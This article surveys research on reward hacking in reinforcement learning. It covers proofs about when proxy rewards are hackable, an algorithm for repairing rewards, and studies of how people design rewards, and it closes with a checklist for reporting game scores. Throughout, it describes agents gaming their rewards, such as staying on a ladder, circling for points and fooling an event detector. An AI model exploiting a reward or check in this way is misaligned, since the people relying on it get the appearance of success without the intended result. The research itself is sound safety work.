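| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 5 |

An agent trained on the altered reward will stay in the instrumental state forever, the worst possible result under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how little of a state's future value leaks into its reward, as long as the prize is large and rare enough.

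They identify two features that make a game vulnerable. The agent can't visit the most rewarding states often, and it can easily stay in or return to a state that leads to them but earns little itself. Montezuma's Revenge has both. In a 2018 experiment, agents learned the game from a reward model trained on human feedback. The player must use a ladder to get to a key, and the model rewarded reaching the top rung. Completing the level would have ended the rewards, so the agent stayed on the ladder.

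Learning a reward from people's choices can cause this problem even if nobody adds a bonus. People tend to choose a move because of where it leads, but the usual method assumes they judge only its immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single moves by where they lead, the learned reward equals the state's future value plus a constant. With that reward, the agent in the three-state example would give up the prize whenever it was worth more than about 1.01 points.

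Their proof of severe harm covers only this small example. They expect the problem in more complex settings but leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their exact definition of mixing reward with value is probably too restrictive for real cases.

The future value of a state is therefore ideal to use as a potential but dangerous to use as a reward. When a researcher uses it as a potential, the agent gains points when it enters the state, loses them when it leaves, and gets nothing extra for staying.

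### Why a safe substitute is so rare

A researcher might hope to find a simplified reward that is always safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call the simplified reward a proxy and compare it with the true reward, which captures everything the designer wants. The two are hackable if there is any pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders:

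proxy(A) > proxy(B), but true(A) < true(B)

If no such pair exists, the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, and an agent that raises its proxy reward can never lower its true reward, though the true reward may stay the same.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each set of three numbers in the table gives the values of cleaning these rooms, in that order.

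| True reward | Proxy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic alone beats the other two rooms by 1 to 0, but should lose by 1 to 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the attic and bedroom beat the kitchen by 2 to 1, but should lose by 2.5 to 3 |

Even the first pair is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 scores 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

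Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the agent may choose any probabilities for its actions. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Small changes in probability let an agent give up a little of one thing for a little of another, so if two rewards give those things different relative weights, some trade will raise one reward and lower the other.

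Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, although it may not be the one a designer would think of. Considering only policies that do well by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small changes in probability.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction to this second result. The policies' visits to states and actions, plotted as points, must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, a reward that scores them differently must either match the true ranking or reverse it.

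The same paper extends the idea to agents that train inside an imperfect model of a game, like the one that played Doom inside a learned model. Even with a finite list of policies, a usable but imperfect model is not guaranteed to rank them safely. The researchers derive a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping such errors below a chosen size.

Unhackability is a very strict standard. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, including policies no agent would ever find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also objects that we cannot determine from a proxy's hackability whether the policy an agent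 actually learns is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is easier to apply. It compares the trained agent with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator, and counts the agent's behaviour as reward hacking only if the agent does worse than the base policy by the true reward. In CoastRunners, the base policy could be a person who simply finishes the race. The boat circling in the lagoon would then count as reward hacking, but an agent that finished faster than the person while occasionally circling for points would not. The result depends on which base policy is chosen.

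The strict result is a good reason to keep measuring the intended goal when repairing a game score. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, before the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so an early check would have found nothing wrong. They recommend limiting the available policies or how hard the agent optimises. In a game, a researcher could remove an action such as pausing, or stop training when the measure of the intended goal starts to fall.

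### Automating the repair

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) turns much of the procedure into an algorithm. The algorithm trains an agent on the current reward and collects episodes from this agent and from a reference policy, which may be quite poor. Someone then says which episode in each pair is better. A neural network learns a correction to add to the original reward, and the process repeats.

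If the reward ranks two episodes the wrong way round, the correction could raise the reward for the better episode or lower it for the worse one, and the person's choice alone does not determine which. The algorithm favours lowering the worse episode's reward, because most exploits come from rewarding something too generously. Where the original reward already agrees with the person's choice, the algorithm tries to leave it unchanged.

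The researchers tested this on four tasks, including the garden with the tomatoes. The repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference policy in every task, and the method did at least as well as every alternative. Without the preference for lowering rewards, the results were worse and less stable. But a program that knew the true reward made all the choices between episodes, so the experiment does not show how well the method works with human judges. Each result is also an average of only three training runs.

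Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer. Performance stayed the same or improved in two of the tasks, but eventually got worse in a third, which involved giving insulin to a simulated patient. Their theoretical guarantee is that, under strong assumptions and once the agent's policy stops changing, the repaired reward is unhackable for a set of only two policies, the agent's and the reference. A different policy could still exploit it.

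### How people design rewards

Most researchers repair rewards by hand, through trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward this way.

The researchers then watched 30 people with training or experience in the field as they designed rewards for a small grid game. The game lasts 200 steps, and the agent scores 1 point for every step on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

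The game is simple, but 53 percent of the participants submitted a reward whose best policy did not match the intended one in every layout. One participant set the rewards as follows:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to stay by the water and drink forever, which scores no points. The ordering looks sensible, since the agent should be neither hungry nor thirsty, but it makes staying by the water more rewarding than leaving to eat. An agent that stays can keep collecting 0.3 per step. If it leaves to eat, it earns 1 per step for a while, then becomes thirsty and may lose 1 per step on the way back to the water, which can be up to nine steps away.

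Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of participants ranked situations by how good they were, while only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Overlooking how rewards add up is the same mistake that creates scoring loops.

Participants also tended to fit their rewards to one algorithm. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The rankings of the rewards under the two discount factors had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. A researcher who changes the discount factor therefore needs to check a repaired reward again.

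The participants were mostly students, they worked quickly, and the study used a single game. Experts with more time might do better, but published rewards also have serious faults. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to research on self-driving cars. The table adapts these checks to games.

| Check | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward give hints about how to play, as well as measuring results? |
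| Wrong order | If everyone agrees that one episode is better than another, does it earn more? |
| Risk | How likely must a gamble be to succeed before it pays on average? |
| Loopholes | Does the trained agent keep doing something undesirable that earns reward? |
| Missing parts | Which parts of the intended goal have no effect on the reward? |
| Double counting | Do two terms reward or penalise the same result? |
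| Trial and error | Did someone adjust the reward until a particular agent did well? |
| Incomplete description | Could a reader reconstruct the whole task? |

Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning.

Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly included shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. They examined ten papers closely and could calculate total rewards for nine. In seven of these, a car that crashed halfway to its destination earned more reward than a car that stayed parked.

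The check on risk exposed the other two. Suppose that in a game, finishing a level at once earns 1,000 points, finishing after collecting extras earns 1,300, and running out of time leaves the player with 300. If the player finishes in time with probability p, the two choices are equal when

1,000 = 1,300p + 300(1 − p), so p = 0.7

The scoring rule therefore favours the gamble whenever it succeeds more than 70 percent of the time, and a designer can decide whether that is acceptable. Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for driving, using rewards from nine papers. Even the strictest reward favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimated drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. One of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

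### Scoring only the outcome

A researcher could avoid many of these faults by rewarding only the final result, such as winning or finishing. The agent then gets no reward for circling targets or for useful steps that it might pursue instead of the goal. In a standard textbook, which Booth and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto recommend using the reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how.

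The drawback is that an agent may never succeed and so never receive a reward. If a task requires six steps in a row and an untrained agent gets each one right a tenth of the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Agents trained only on the rare points in Montezuma's Revenge had this problem.

Researchers may still give up on simple rewards too early. In the game with food and water, every available algorithm could learn from the score alone, yet 97 percent of participants added shaping. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 of the participants' rewards, the unmodified score gave the best results with two of the four algorithms. OpenAI Five reached a respectable level in Dota 2 when researchers rewarded only winning, though it learned much more slowly.

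Rewarding only the outcome still leaves some loopholes. The StarCraft agents that let the built-in AI fight for them did win their battles, and the NetHack agent that ate a hallucinogen fooled a detector that checked for a single final event. A rule that rewards only winning also leaves out how the agent wins. Gran Turismo Sophy drove far too aggressively when researchers removed its collision penalties.

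A researcher can sensibly start by rewarding the outcome alone, with penalties for any results that are unacceptable in themselves. If the agent learns nothing, the researcher can add potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues also suggest temporary shaping. For example, a collision penalty could start small, so that an unskilled agent doesn't learn to avoid driving, and rise to its proper value as the agent improves. In either case, the researcher should judge the final agent by the outcome, not by the shaped reward.

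### What a report of a game score should disclose

Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave the full reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the time between decisions. They had to ask the authors of the other nine for the missing details. A reader needs those four facts and several others to interpret a score:

- **The scoring rule:** the version of the game, its point values, and every change to the reward, with shaping listed separately.
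- **The training settings:** the discount factor, the time between decisions, and what ends an episode in training and in testing.
- **The intended goal:** a definition, and the agent's results on a separate measure of it.
- **The agent's conditions:** the available actions, time limits, any added randomness and, for a language model, the instructions and harness.
- **The comparison:** who the human players were, how many took part, and what they were trying to do.
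- **The spread of results:** the number of training runs and test episodes, and whether a few of them produced most of the points.
- **Exploits:** which ones the researchers allowed, which they found, and how they fixed them, including rewards they tried and abandoned.
- **Recordings:** complete episodes chosen at random, along with the best and the worst.
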